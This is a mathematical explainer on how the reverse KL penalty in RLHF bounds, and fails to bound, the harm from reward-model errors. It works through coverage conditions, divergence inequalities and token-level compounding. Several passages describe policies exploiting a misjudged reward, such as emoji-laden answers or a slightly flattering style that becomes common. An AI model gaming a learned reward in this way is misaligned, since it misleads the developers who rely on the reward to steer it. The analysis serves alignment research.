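# Reverse KL penalties in RLHF: why a bounded divergence can leave large errors

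## RLHF, the reverse KL penalty and data coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions, ask people to choose the better of two of its answers, and train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The standard penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty keeps the model's answers fluent and varied, and developers also rely on it to limit the damage when the predicted judgements are wrong. How well it limits this damage depends on how often the starting model produces each response.

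### From preferences to a reward model

In the theory of RLHF, a language model is a *policy* π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. A real model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole response as a single action. This simplification loses little, because the model's own choices are the only source of randomness between tokens. The problem becomes a contextual bandit, the reinforcement learning term for a setting where the policy receives a prompt, picks one response and gets a score. The formulas below omit the prompt because each holds for one prompt at a time, and averaging over prompts gives the general version.

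The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before RLHF. It is normally produced by supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained network learns to imitate good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which the reference policy also supplies the data by producing two responses to each prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one.

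To turn these choices into scores, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a true reward r*(y), and that the labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r*(y₁)) / [exp(r*(y₁)) + exp(r*(y₂))] = σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A reward gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time, a gap of 3 that it wins 95% of the time. The assumption rules out circular preferences. It also makes only differences visible: if all responses to a prompt gained 10 points, the labels would look exactly the same. Preference data can therefore fix the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged as well, so the ambiguity does no harm.

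The reward model, r̂, is often the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts r̂ to maximise the average of log σ(r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻)) over the labelled pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other one. This is maximum likelihood for a yes-or-no prediction.

### The penalised objective

Policy training then looks for the π that maximises

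E_π[r̂(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference. Developers would like to maximise J(π), the same expression with the true reward r* in place of the learned one.

The divergence in this objective is the *reverse* KL, the average log of the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the trained policy's own responses:

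KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The density ratio is a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats. *Forward* KL swaps the two policies, so KL(π_ref‖π) = E_ref[log(π_ref(y)/π(y))] is an average over the reference policy's responses.

Forward and reverse KL require different samples to estimate. A developer can estimate forward KL from a fixed file of reference responses by computing each one's probability under π and π_ref. Reverse KL averages over the trained policy, which changes with every update, so the developer has to keep generating fresh responses during training. These need no human labels, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. Reweighting the old reference responses by their density ratios is an alternative in principle, but a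 finite file will probably contain none of the responses that can dominate the reverse KL, which are likely under π but almost never produced by π_ref.

Reverse KL is infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref cannot, whereas forward KL is infinite if π cannot produce a response that π_ref can. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) associates forward KL with supervised training on given data and reverse KL with reinforcement learning on the model's own samples.

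Implementations usually apply the penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard method, which is to penalize each token by β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to it, and to add the reward model's score at the end of the response. The token penalties sum to β times the log density ratio of the whole response, so the total penalty is the same as when the response is treated as a single action.

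RLHF penalises divergence from a reference policy for two reasons. The first is that a policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the single best response, or on a few tied responses, even if the reward is perfect, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The second is that the reward is imperfect. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention policies that fill their answers with bold type and emoji because the reward model scores them highly. Researchers have tried other divergences, but most practical implementations still use reverse KL, according to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026).

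### The Gibbs policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)]

makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Now put this expression for r into the objective of an arbitrary policy π. The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

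A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective's value there is β·log Z. This policy is called the *Gibbs policy* because it has the form of a Gibbs distribution from physics.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a plain answer, a good one, and an odd one that the reference policy gives 1% of the time.

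| Response | π_ref | True reward | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 1 | 0.361 | 0.027 |
| Good | 0.39 | 2 | 0.637 | 0.973 |
| Odd | 0.01 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Reverse KL from π_ref | 0 | | 0.13 nats | 0.80 nats |

At β = 1, the optimal policy favors the good answer but still gives the plain one more than a third of the time. At β = 0.25, it gives the good answer almost every time.

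The last equation also measures how far any other policy falls short. With the true reward in it, it reads

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan state this identity exactly, and Korbak and colleagues had earlier used the same relation to recast RLHF as approximating a target distribution. From here on, π* means the Gibbs policy for the true reward, and "loss" means the gap J(π*) − J(π). The reference policy gives an easy check at β = 1. Its penalty is zero, so its value is its average reward, 0.60·1 + 0.39·2 = 1.38. The optimal value is log Z = 1.51. The loss is therefore 0.13, which matches KL(π_ref‖π*) computed directly.

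### Where the learned reward is reliable

RLHF cannot compute π*, because nobody has r*. Training aims at the Gibbs policy for the learned reward instead; call it π̂. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, split its loss into parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β·KL(π*‖π̂).

The KL term can only lower the bound, so the loss is at most the sum of two averages, neither taken over responses from π_ref. The first is how much the reward model underrates the optimal policy's responses, and the second is how much it overrates the trained policy's responses.

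Yet π_ref is where the evidence lies. The reward model learned from pairs that the reference policy wrote, and a response that never turned up in those pairs had no direct influence on the fit. Supervised learning can promise that the squared error is small on average over the distribution that supplied the data:

E_ref[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²] ≤ ε.

The guarantee applies on average and may not hold for any particular response. Song and colleagues regard a response-by-response guarantee as unrealistic. Even the average guarantee holds only up to a constant for each prompt, which the Bradley–Terry model does not determine.

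Getting from the reference policy to another policy π takes one line of algebra. Multiply and divide by π_ref inside the average:

E_π[(r̂ − r*)²] = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·(r̂ − r*)²].

The density ratio now weights each squared error. If the ratio never exceeds a constant C, the mean squared error under π is at most C·ε, and the average error is at most √(C·ε). Song and colleagues apply the same step to pairs of responses, because only differences in reward are identifiable. The weight on each pair is a product of two ratios, which gives a bound of order C·√ε.

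Suppose that in the example above the reward model scores the plain and good answers correctly but gives the odd one 3 points instead of 0. Under the reference policy the mean squared error is 0.01·9 = 0.09, which would look acceptable in a test on held-out data. Under a policy that gives the odd answer with probability 0.36, the error is 3.2, because the same reward model's one mistake now has about 36 times the weight.

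### Three kinds of coverage

"Coverage" refers to conditions that limit this weight. They all bound the density ratio above by a constant C, but they differ in which policies the bound applies to.

- **Global coverage:** π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C for every response and every possible policy.
- **KL-ball coverage:** the same ceiling, but only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference is below a given radius.
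- **Single-policy coverage:** the same ceiling for one chosen policy, normally π*. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, also calls this single-policy concentrability.

For the three-response example the constants come out as follows.

| Condition | Policy with the largest ratio (plain, good, odd) | Smallest possible C |
|---|---|---|
| Global | (0, 0, 1) | 100 |
| KL ball, radius 1 nat | (0.39, 0.25, 0.36) | 36 |
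| KL ball, radius 0.1 nats | (0.56, 0.36, 0.08) | 8 |
| Single policy, π* at β = 0.25 | (0.03, 0.97, 0.00) | 2.5 |

The optimal policy π* practically never gives the odd answer, and the reference covers π* well. But the policies within one nat of the reference include both π*, at 0.80 nats, and a policy that gives the odd answer more than a third of the time. As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* observes, a limit on KL determines which policies need coverage but does not by itself provide an upper bound on coverage.

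Global coverage is unrealistic for real language models. It requires π_ref to give every response a probability of at least 1/C, so C must be at least the number of possible responses. That number is about 10²⁴⁹ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 53 tokens, the maximum length in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment. Single-policy coverage is a much weaker requirement. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) builds its theory on it. A constant of 1 means that the data come from the optimal policy itself, and larger constants describe data that mix in more of other behaviour.

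Papers define coverage slightly differently. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) averages the density ratio over the policy's own responses instead of taking its maximum, which gives 2.4 rather than 2.5 for π* in the last row. Zhao and colleagues don't use density ratios. They measure how far two candidate reward functions can disagree on one response when they nearly agree on average under the reference policy. Their constant can be much smaller when the reward functions are simple, such as linear functions with few parameters.

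### Pessimism

Single-policy coverage can be enough if an algorithm uses *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated reward of each response in proportion to its uncertainty. Suppose one response has a single rating of 1.0 and another has a thousand ratings that average 0.8. The first has the higher average, but subtracting 1/√n from each, where n is the number of ratings, gives 0 and about 0.77, so a pessimistic algorithm picks the second. In Xiong and colleagues' decomposition of the loss, if the lowered reward r̂ never exceeds the true reward r*, the average of r̂ − r* under π̂ cannot be positive, whatever π̂ is. That leaves only the error under π*, and coverage of π* is enough to bound it.

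Like pessimism, the KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from the data. However, the penalty depends only on the density ratio, so it is the same whether the reward model was trained on a hundred labels or a million. True pessimism needs an estimate of uncertainty for every response, and Huang and colleagues call the lack of an efficient way to get one perhaps the greatest barrier to using pessimism in language models.

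### Two meanings of "online", and DPO

Papers on RLHF use the word "online" inconsistently. Song and colleagues call an algorithm online if it samples from the policy during training, even when a fixed reward model scores the samples and no one provides new labels. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that most RLHF systems have used, is online in this sense. Xiong and colleagues call the same procedure "offline PPO" and reserve "online" for methods that ask people to judge the policy's new responses during training. Zhao and colleagues name PPO as the most representative online algorithm, but later in the same paragraph they define online algorithms as those that query for more preferences. The difference matters because new labels can correct the reward model where the policy has moved, while extra samples scored by a fixed reward model only help to measure the KL and optimise the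 score. Below, *on-policy RLHF* means sampling with a fixed reward model, and *RLHF with new labels* means also collecting new human judgements.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy directly to the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It expresses the reward as β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant and substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels. Training draws no samples from π, so it does not measure the reverse KL.

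On-policy RLHF measures the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), and can keep it small. Song and colleagues proved that this is enough when the reference policy covers the whole KL ball, and they conjectured that it is not enough when the reference policy covers only π*. Both statements depend on whether a reward error that is small on the reference policy's responses stays small on the trained policy's responses when training keeps the reverse KL below a fixed bound.

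## How large a density ratio a small KL divergence permits

The reverse KL averages the logs of density ratios over the trained policy's responses, so a large ratio on a few responses adds little to it. A ratio of a million has a logarithm of 13.8, so if it applies to 1% of the responses, it adds 0.14 nats. Song and colleagues note, in a remark beside their definition of KL-ball coverage, that when the reverse KL is K, the density ratio at a response y can be as large as exp(K/π(y)). They call this an exponential amplification of error and base their conjecture about single-policy coverage on it.

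### The largest ratio at one response

The remark gives the formula without a derivation, but the calculation is short. Let the trained policy give response y probability q, and let the reference give it a smaller probability p. Merge all other responses into one outcome, "anything else". Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, a property called the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove for a whole family of divergences. So

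K ≥ q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)).

The second term is negative, but it never falls below p − q. Therefore q·log(q/p) − q ≤ K, which rearranges to

q/p ≤ e·exp(K/q).

For the lower bound, we can choose p so that the two-outcome divergence equals K. The second term is at most zero, so the first is at least K, and q/p is at least exp(K/q). The largest possible ratio is therefore between exp(K/q) and e · exp(K/q), so the remark is correct up to a factor of e.

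With K = 0.1, the maximum ratio for a response that the trained policy gives 10% of the time is between 2.7 and 7.4. At 1% of the time the range is 22,000 to 60,000, and at 0.1% it starts at 3×10⁴³. The maximum rises as the policy uses the response less because the formula fixes the policy's probability q and lets the reference probability p be as small as necessary, about 10⁻⁴⁷ in the last case. In a real model p is already fixed and the ratio can't exceed 1/p, so it is more useful to start from p and ask how large q can get.

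### Making a rare event common

Let A be any set of responses, for example all those containing a phrase that the reward model overrates, and let p be its total probability under the reference. The cheapest way to raise this probability to q is to multiply every response in A by q/p and every other response by (1−q)/(1−p). The cost in nats is

kl(q, p) = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)),

and the merging argument shows that no policy can do it for less. So the most that a policy within K nats of the reference can give A is the q that solves kl(q, p) = K. If K is at least log(1/p), the policy can produce A every time.

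When p is small, most of the KL divergence comes from q·log(1/p), so q is roughly K/log(1/p). The table gives exact solutions, with the density ratio q/p in brackets.

| Reference probability p | K = 0.01 | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.82% (8) | 3.7% (37) | 22% (220) | 100% (1,000) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.16% (1,600) | 1.2% (12,000) | 9.5% (95,000) | 76% (760,000) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.079% (790,000) | 0.68% (6.8 million) | 5.9% (59 million) | 52% (520 million) |
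| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.027% (3×10¹⁶) | 0.26% (3×10¹⁷) | 2.4% (2×10¹⁸) | 23% (2×10¹⁹) |

A KL divergence of just K = 0.01 nats allows the policy to make a one-in-a-million event 1,600 times as likely as it is under the reference model. Rarer events are only slightly better protected. At K = 1, lowering the event's reference probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁰ only lowers its maximum probability under the policy from 9.5% to 2.4%.

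Ordinary RLHF can produce these policies. Suppose all responses are equally good and the learned reward is too high by b on A. The Gibbs policy then multiplies the odds of A by exp(b/β). Raising the probability of A from one in a million to 1.2% requires b = 9.4β, which is less than one reward point at β = 0.1. However, Huang and colleagues note that the Gibbs policy's density ratio is at most about exp(R/β) when rewards lie between 0 and R. This bound is about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

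A published form of the event calculation comes from research on pretraining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how often a distribution π produces responses that are at least N times likelier under it than under a second distribution. Translated to RLHF, their bound is

P_π[π(y)/π_ref(y) ≥ N] ≤ K / (log N − 1 + 1/N).

With K = 0.1, at most 1.7% of a policy's responses can have a ratio above 1,000, and at most 0.8% can have one above a million. Chen and colleagues also give a two-outcome example in which the bound is nearly tight, using the same construction as above.

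Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) read the same arithmetic more favourably. They write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL constraint keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. The table shows that this holds only when K is far below log(1/p). At 0.01 nats, a one-in-a-million outcome can rise to about 1 in 640, and at 10 nats to three in four. Whether 1 in 640 counts as very unlikely depends on the outcome. Cohen and colleagues are surely right that KL is better than total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets any outcome reach 10%, including one that the reference never produces.

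They worry that the KL constraint measures divergence from a model of trusted people rather than from the people themselves. A model trained to imitate trusted people cannot be sure what they would never do, so it assigns some probability to those actions. The constraint uses the model's probability p, which may be much larger than the people's. In their simplest example, a trusted policy never takes some action, while the reference and the trained policy both take it with the same small probability. The trained policy then has zero KL divergence from the reference but infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy.

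### What a KL limit does guarantee

A large density ratio does not necessarily mean a large error. In the example with a ratio of 12,000, responses that made up a millionth of the total now make up 1.2%. If the reward model's error on any single response is bounded, the damage is at most that bound on 1.2% of responses.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality turns this into a general guarantee. For any function g of the response,

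E_π[g] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(g)].

The inequality follows from the identity behind the Gibbs policy by setting β = 1, replacing the reward with g, and dropping a KL divergence term, which cannot be negative. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves it separately using Jensen's inequality. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities* (2020) uses it to transfer a bound from one distribution to another.

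Suppose the learned reward is never off by more than B, and write X for its squared error, so that X lies between 0 and B² and averages ε under the reference. Put g = λX for some positive λ. The exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so

E_ref[exp(λX)] ≤ 1 + (ε/B²)·(exp(λB²) − 1).

Choosing λ = log(B²/ε)/B² makes the right-hand side less than 2. Substitute this into the inequality and divide by λ:

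E_π[(r̂ − r*)²] ≤ B²·(K + log 2) / log(B²/ε).

The bound depends on the reference error ε only through a logarithm. At K = 10 and B = 1, cutting ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ lowers the bound only from 0.77 to 0.58, whereas the same cut would lower the C·ε bound that coverage gives by a factor of a hundred. With the logarithmic bound, guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 0.5 under π at 10 nats requires ε near 3×10⁻¹⁹.

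Very little of this comes from looseness in the proof. A reward model can be wrong by exactly B on an event of probability p = ε/B² and right everywhere else. Its mean squared error is then ε under the reference and B²·q under the policy that raises the event's probability to q. With the best λ instead of the convenient one, the upper bound is exactly B²·q. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) shows more generally that the smallest value of (K + log E_ref[exp(λX)])/λ is the average of X under an exponentially reweighted distribution whose KL divergence from the reference is exactly K nats.

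With B = 1, then, the percentages in the table above are also the worst possible mean squared errors when the reference error is p. For p = 10⁻⁶ the simple formula gives 0.77 at 10 nats, where the exact worst case is 0.76. It is much looser at 0.1 nats, 0.057 against 0.012, because the log 2 outweighs K. The exact calculation also shows how accurate the reward model must be on the reference policy's responses, again with B = 1:

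| Reverse KL | ε needed for a root-mean-square error of 0.5 | ε needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.1 | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| 1 nat | 0.002 | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 10 nats | 4×10⁻¹⁹ | 2×10⁻⁴³⁷ |

No amount of human labelling produces errors like those in the bottom row. By contrast, a KL limit of a tenth of a nat gives a useful guarantee for bounded errors, whatever the density ratios are. The bound B is essential because errors with heavy enough tails make E_ref[exp(λX)] infinite, and the inequality then holds trivially.

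Pinsker's inequality is more familiar but gives a weaker bound here. It limits the total variation distance to √(K/2), so the mean squared error can rise by at most B²·√(K/2). At K = 0.1 this limit is 0.22·B², however small the reference error was, and from K = 2 upwards it is at least B², which the squared error cannot exceed anyway.

### The average ratio is at least exp(KL)

The calculations so far concern the worst policy within K nats. There is also a floor that applies to every policy. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the log of an average is at least the average of the logs:

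log E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] ≥ E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = KL(π‖π_ref).

The average density ratio under π is therefore at least exp(KL). This average is Huang and colleagues' coverage constant, so a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference has a constant of at least 22,000, whatever method produced it. Song and colleagues measured divergences between 27 and 69 nats in their summarisation runs, and even 27 nats implies a constant of at least 5×10¹¹.

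The two sides are equal when π is the reference policy restricted to some event, because the density ratio is then the same for every output π can produce. In other cases the average ratio can be far above the lower bound. For example, a policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1.2% has a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, which gives a lower bound of 1.1, but its average ratio is 143.

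A closely related result concerns importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample by its density ratio. Estimating a reward model's error under π from the reference policy's responses is an example. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that an accurate estimate generally takes about exp(KL) samples, and that this many is enough. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a similar requirement and points out that it still applies when the average ratio is infinite.

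The rule has a condition that matters for rare errors. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the exact theorem: with exp(KL + t) samples, the expected relative error is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2·√P(log ratio > KL + t/2).

The second term is small only if the log ratio rarely goes far above its own average. In the example with an average ratio of 143, the KL is 0.1, so by the rule of thumb a couple of samples should be enough. But the log ratio is 9.4 on 1.2% of the policy's responses, which keeps the second term at 0.22 until t reaches about 18.6. It would take around a million reference responses to see the event even once.

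*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) studies the harder task of choosing one of n samples from the reference so that the choice is distributed almost as if it came from π. If all we know is that the KL is at most K, about exp(K/δ) samples are enough to get within total variation distance δ, and nearly matching lower bounds show that some pairs of distributions need about that many. The exponent has the same form as the one in Song and colleagues' remark, with δ in place of π(y). Both δ and π(y) are fractions of the policy's responses that can have an enormous density ratio even when the KL is small.

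### Divergences that limit the ratio more tightly

KL belongs to a family of divergences named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For an order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence of π from the reference is

D_α = (1/(α−1))·log E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y))^α].

A higher order gives more weight to large ratios. As α approaches 1 the formula becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is the log of the average ratio under π, which equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]. (Huang and colleagues define χ² as half of this.) As α goes to infinity it becomes the log of the maximum ratio, the quantity that coverage conditions bound. van Erven and Harremoës prove that D_α never decreases as the order rises. So

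KL ≤ log(average ratio) ≤ log(maximum ratio),

and the first of these inequalities is the one just derived from Jensen. For the policy that raises a one-in-a-million event to 1.2%, the three values are 0.1, 5.0 and 9.4. A limit on a high order is therefore also a limit on every lower one, while a limit on KL implies nothing comparable about orders 2 and above.

The next table shows, for each measure, how likely a one-in-a-million event can become when that measure is limited to about 0.1. The measures have different scales, so the last column, which shows how the answer depends on p, is the fairer comparison.

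| Limit | Highest probability of the event | For a general small p |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 + p |
| KL ≤ 0.1 | 1.2% | roughly K/log(1/p) |
| Chi-squared ≤ 0.1 | 0.03% | about √(χ²·p) |
| Maximum ratio ≤ 1.1 | 0.00011% | 1.1·p |

Under a chi-squared limit, rarity gives real protection. Making an event a hundred times rarer makes its highest possible probability ten times smaller. The same holds for the reward error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

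E_π[|r̂ − r*|] ≤ √((1 + χ²)·ε),

so better accuracy on the reference policy's responses carries over at a square-root rate, and the bound does not need B at all. Huang and colleagues single out this property, which KL lacks, and base a training method on it. Block and Polyanskiy find the same contrast in sampling, where a chi-squared limit brings the number of samples down from about exp(K/δ) to about χ²/δ.

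For a given policy, the chi-squared divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, and it is extremely large for a model whose KL from its reference is tens of nats. A developer who limits chi-squared has to accept a policy that stays much closer to the reference on rare responses, including good ones.

### Averaging over prompts

When there are many prompts instead of one, Song and colleagues' condition requires every policy whose *average* KL across prompts is within the radius to have a bounded density ratio on *every* prompt.

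If the average KL divergence is limited to K nats, a policy that differs from the reference only on one prompt can diverge by K/ρ nats there, where ρ is that prompt's share of all prompts. For example, if the limit is 0.01 nats and the prompt appears once in a thousand, the policy can diverge by 10 nats on that prompt, enough to raise a response's probability from one in a million to 76%. If the divergence were spread evenly over all prompts, the same limit would allow that probability to rise only to 0.16%. In the formula from the remark, the exponent K/π(y) becomes K/(ρ·π(y|x)).

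For rare prompts, KL-ball coverage therefore differs little from global coverage. A policy that always answers one prompt with a response of reference probability p, and otherwise matches the reference, has a KL divergence of ρ·log(1/p) nats, where ρ is the prompt's share of the total. Song and colleagues' experiment has roughly 10²⁴⁹ possible summaries, so at least one has a reference probability of at most 10⁻²⁴⁹, and its log(1/p) is at least 573. If that value is close to 573 and K = 10, the KL ball includes a policy that always gives this response to a prompt making up less than 1.7% of the total. Few training sets contain any prompt more often than that. The coverage constant must then be at least 10²⁴⁹, as under global coverage.

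Concentrating the divergence on one prompt affects the average loss less than it affects the coverage constant. The Donsker–Varadhan bound applies to prompts and responses jointly and uses the average KL, so this concentration cannot push the average squared error above the limit already derived. It does change how the error is distributed across prompts. An evaluation that averages over prompts could give a good score even though the policy fails on one of them most of the time.

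### Multiplication over tokens

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the density ratio between two models is the product of their token-level ratios. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 500 tokens gives a ratio of about 5×10²⁰ for the whole response. The KL divergence only adds across tokens, as Cohen and colleagues note for their setting.

A small, steady preference shows what this can do. Suppose that at each of 1,000 tokens the reference chooses between two words with equal probability, and the trained policy chooses the first word 57% of the time. The divergence is just under 0.01 nats per token, and someone looking at any single token would struggle to notice the change. Over the whole response:

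- the reverse KL is 9.8 nats, which corresponds to a ratio of about 19,000;
- the average density ratio is about 3×10⁸;
- the maximum ratio, for a response that uses the first word every time, is 8×10⁵⁶.

Roughly five in a million of the reference policy's responses use the first word at least 570 times, compared with about half of the trained policy's. If those words are slightly more flattering than the alternatives, for example, a style that labellers almost never saw has become normal. A reward model that misjudges that style would have shown almost no error on the reference policy's responses.

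A KL figure therefore means little without the number of tokens it covers. The practical version of the algorithm in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* divides each log ratio by the number of tokens, and the paper warns that the result is not the sequence-level reverse KL used in its theorem. For example, 0.01 nats per token is 1 nat over a 100-token answer but 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, and the guarantees above differ greatly between those totals.

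However, the share of responses with a large density ratio does not always grow with response length. Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and compared each model with the distribution that had produced its training data. The KL grew in proportion to path length, but the share of responses with a large density ratio did not grow. Most of the training graphs were easy, and 6% belonged to classes too hard for the model to learn. These hard graphs contributed to the large KL, but their share of the data did not grow with path length. The models were trained to imitate data, however, not to maximise a reward. RLHF moves probability towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so if the reward model overrates a rare style, the training objective directly favours making that style common.

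## The guarantee under KL-ball coverage and the two questions it left open

Song and colleagues prove their guarantee for KL-ball coverage in a few lines, using two steps. First, if the learned reward is bounded, the KL penalty keeps the trained policy within a known distance of the reference policy. Second, if the reference policy covers every policy within that distance, a small reward error on the reference policy's responses implies a small loss. The theorem's value depends on how often a language model can meet the coverage condition.

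### A bounded reward limits the KL divergence

Suppose every learned reward lies between −R′ and R′. Then

KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

This is Lemma 4.1 in the paper. The trained policy π̂ maximises the penalised objective, so it scores at least as well as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero:

E_π̂[r̂] − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r̂].

Two averages of r̂ can differ by at most 2R′, and rearranging gives the lemma. Song and colleagues instead derive it from the formula for the Gibbs policy and Jensen's inequality. The bound depends only on the width of the reward range, since adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. If rewards span one point and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 10 nats.

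In this form, the lemma holds for any policy whose penalised score is at least as high as the starting model's, so the optimiser need not be perfect. The lemma does need the bound on r̂, which developers usually enforce by clipping or normalising the scores. Without a bound, a reward model could give a very rare response a score so high that the optimal policy would shift towards that response however large the KL penalty.

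### From reward error to loss

Theorem 4.2 takes a trained policy π̂ that exactly maximises the penalised learned reward and makes three assumptions:

- the learned reward stays within ±R′;
- its mean squared error under the reference is at most ε;
- every policy within 2R′/β nats of the reference has a density ratio of at most C on every response.

The conclusion is that the loss J(π*) − J(π̂) is at most of order C·√ε.

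To follow the proof, write d(y) = r*(y) − r̂(y) for the reward error. Because π̂ is optimal for the learned reward,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E[d(y₁) − d(y₂)], with y₁ drawn from π* and y₂ from π̂.

This is the decomposition from Xiong and colleagues with the KL term dropped. Only this step needs exact optimisation, and if the policy misses the optimum by δ, the bound grows by δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average difference is at most its root mean square, √E[(d(y₁) − d(y₂))²].

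The next step replaces both policies with the reference. Each pair then carries the weight

[π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] · [π̂(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)],

which coverage limits to C². (The published proof prints the global constant here, but the argument uses the ball's.) For two independent reference responses, the mean squared difference in d is twice its variance, so it is at most 2ε. With the constants filled in, the theorem reads

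J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C·√(2ε).

The proof uses only differences in d, so a reward model that is off by a constant for each prompt does no harm.

The lemma shows that π̂ is in the ball, but the weight also contains π*, and the published proof does not show that π* is there too. If the true reward stays within ±R, the same lemma puts π* within 2R/β nats of the reference. So R ≤ R′ is enough, and this holds whenever the reward model can represent the true reward. Otherwise the theorem can fail. Suppose the reward model gives every response a reward of 0. Then R′ = 0, the ball contains only the reference policy, and C = 1. Let the true reward be 1 for a response with reference probability 10⁻⁴ and 0 for everything else. The error ε is 10⁻⁴, so the bound is 0.014. But at β = 0.05 the optimal policy gives that response almost every time, and the loss is 0.54. Enlarging the radius to 2·max(R, R′)/β makes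 the theorem hold.

The dependence on C is also worse than it needs to be. Subtract from d its average under the reference, which leaves all differences unchanged, and bound the average error under each policy separately by √(C·ε). This gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·√(C·ε).

At C = 10,000, the factor in front of √ε falls from about 14,000 to 200.

Even the improved bound can be very loose. In the earlier three-response example, the reward model gives the odd answer 3 points instead of 0. With β = 1, the learned rewards span three points, so the radius is 3 nats, and C is 77. With ε = 0.09, the published bound is 33 and the improved one is 5.3, but the actual loss is 0.087. The trained policy produces the odd answer only about 4% of the time, but the bound has to hold for every policy in the ball, including some that produce it 77% of the time.

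### Why DPO gets no such guarantee

DPO has no separate reward model whose output a developer could clip. Its implied reward, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, is infinite for any response that the policy can produce but the reference cannot.

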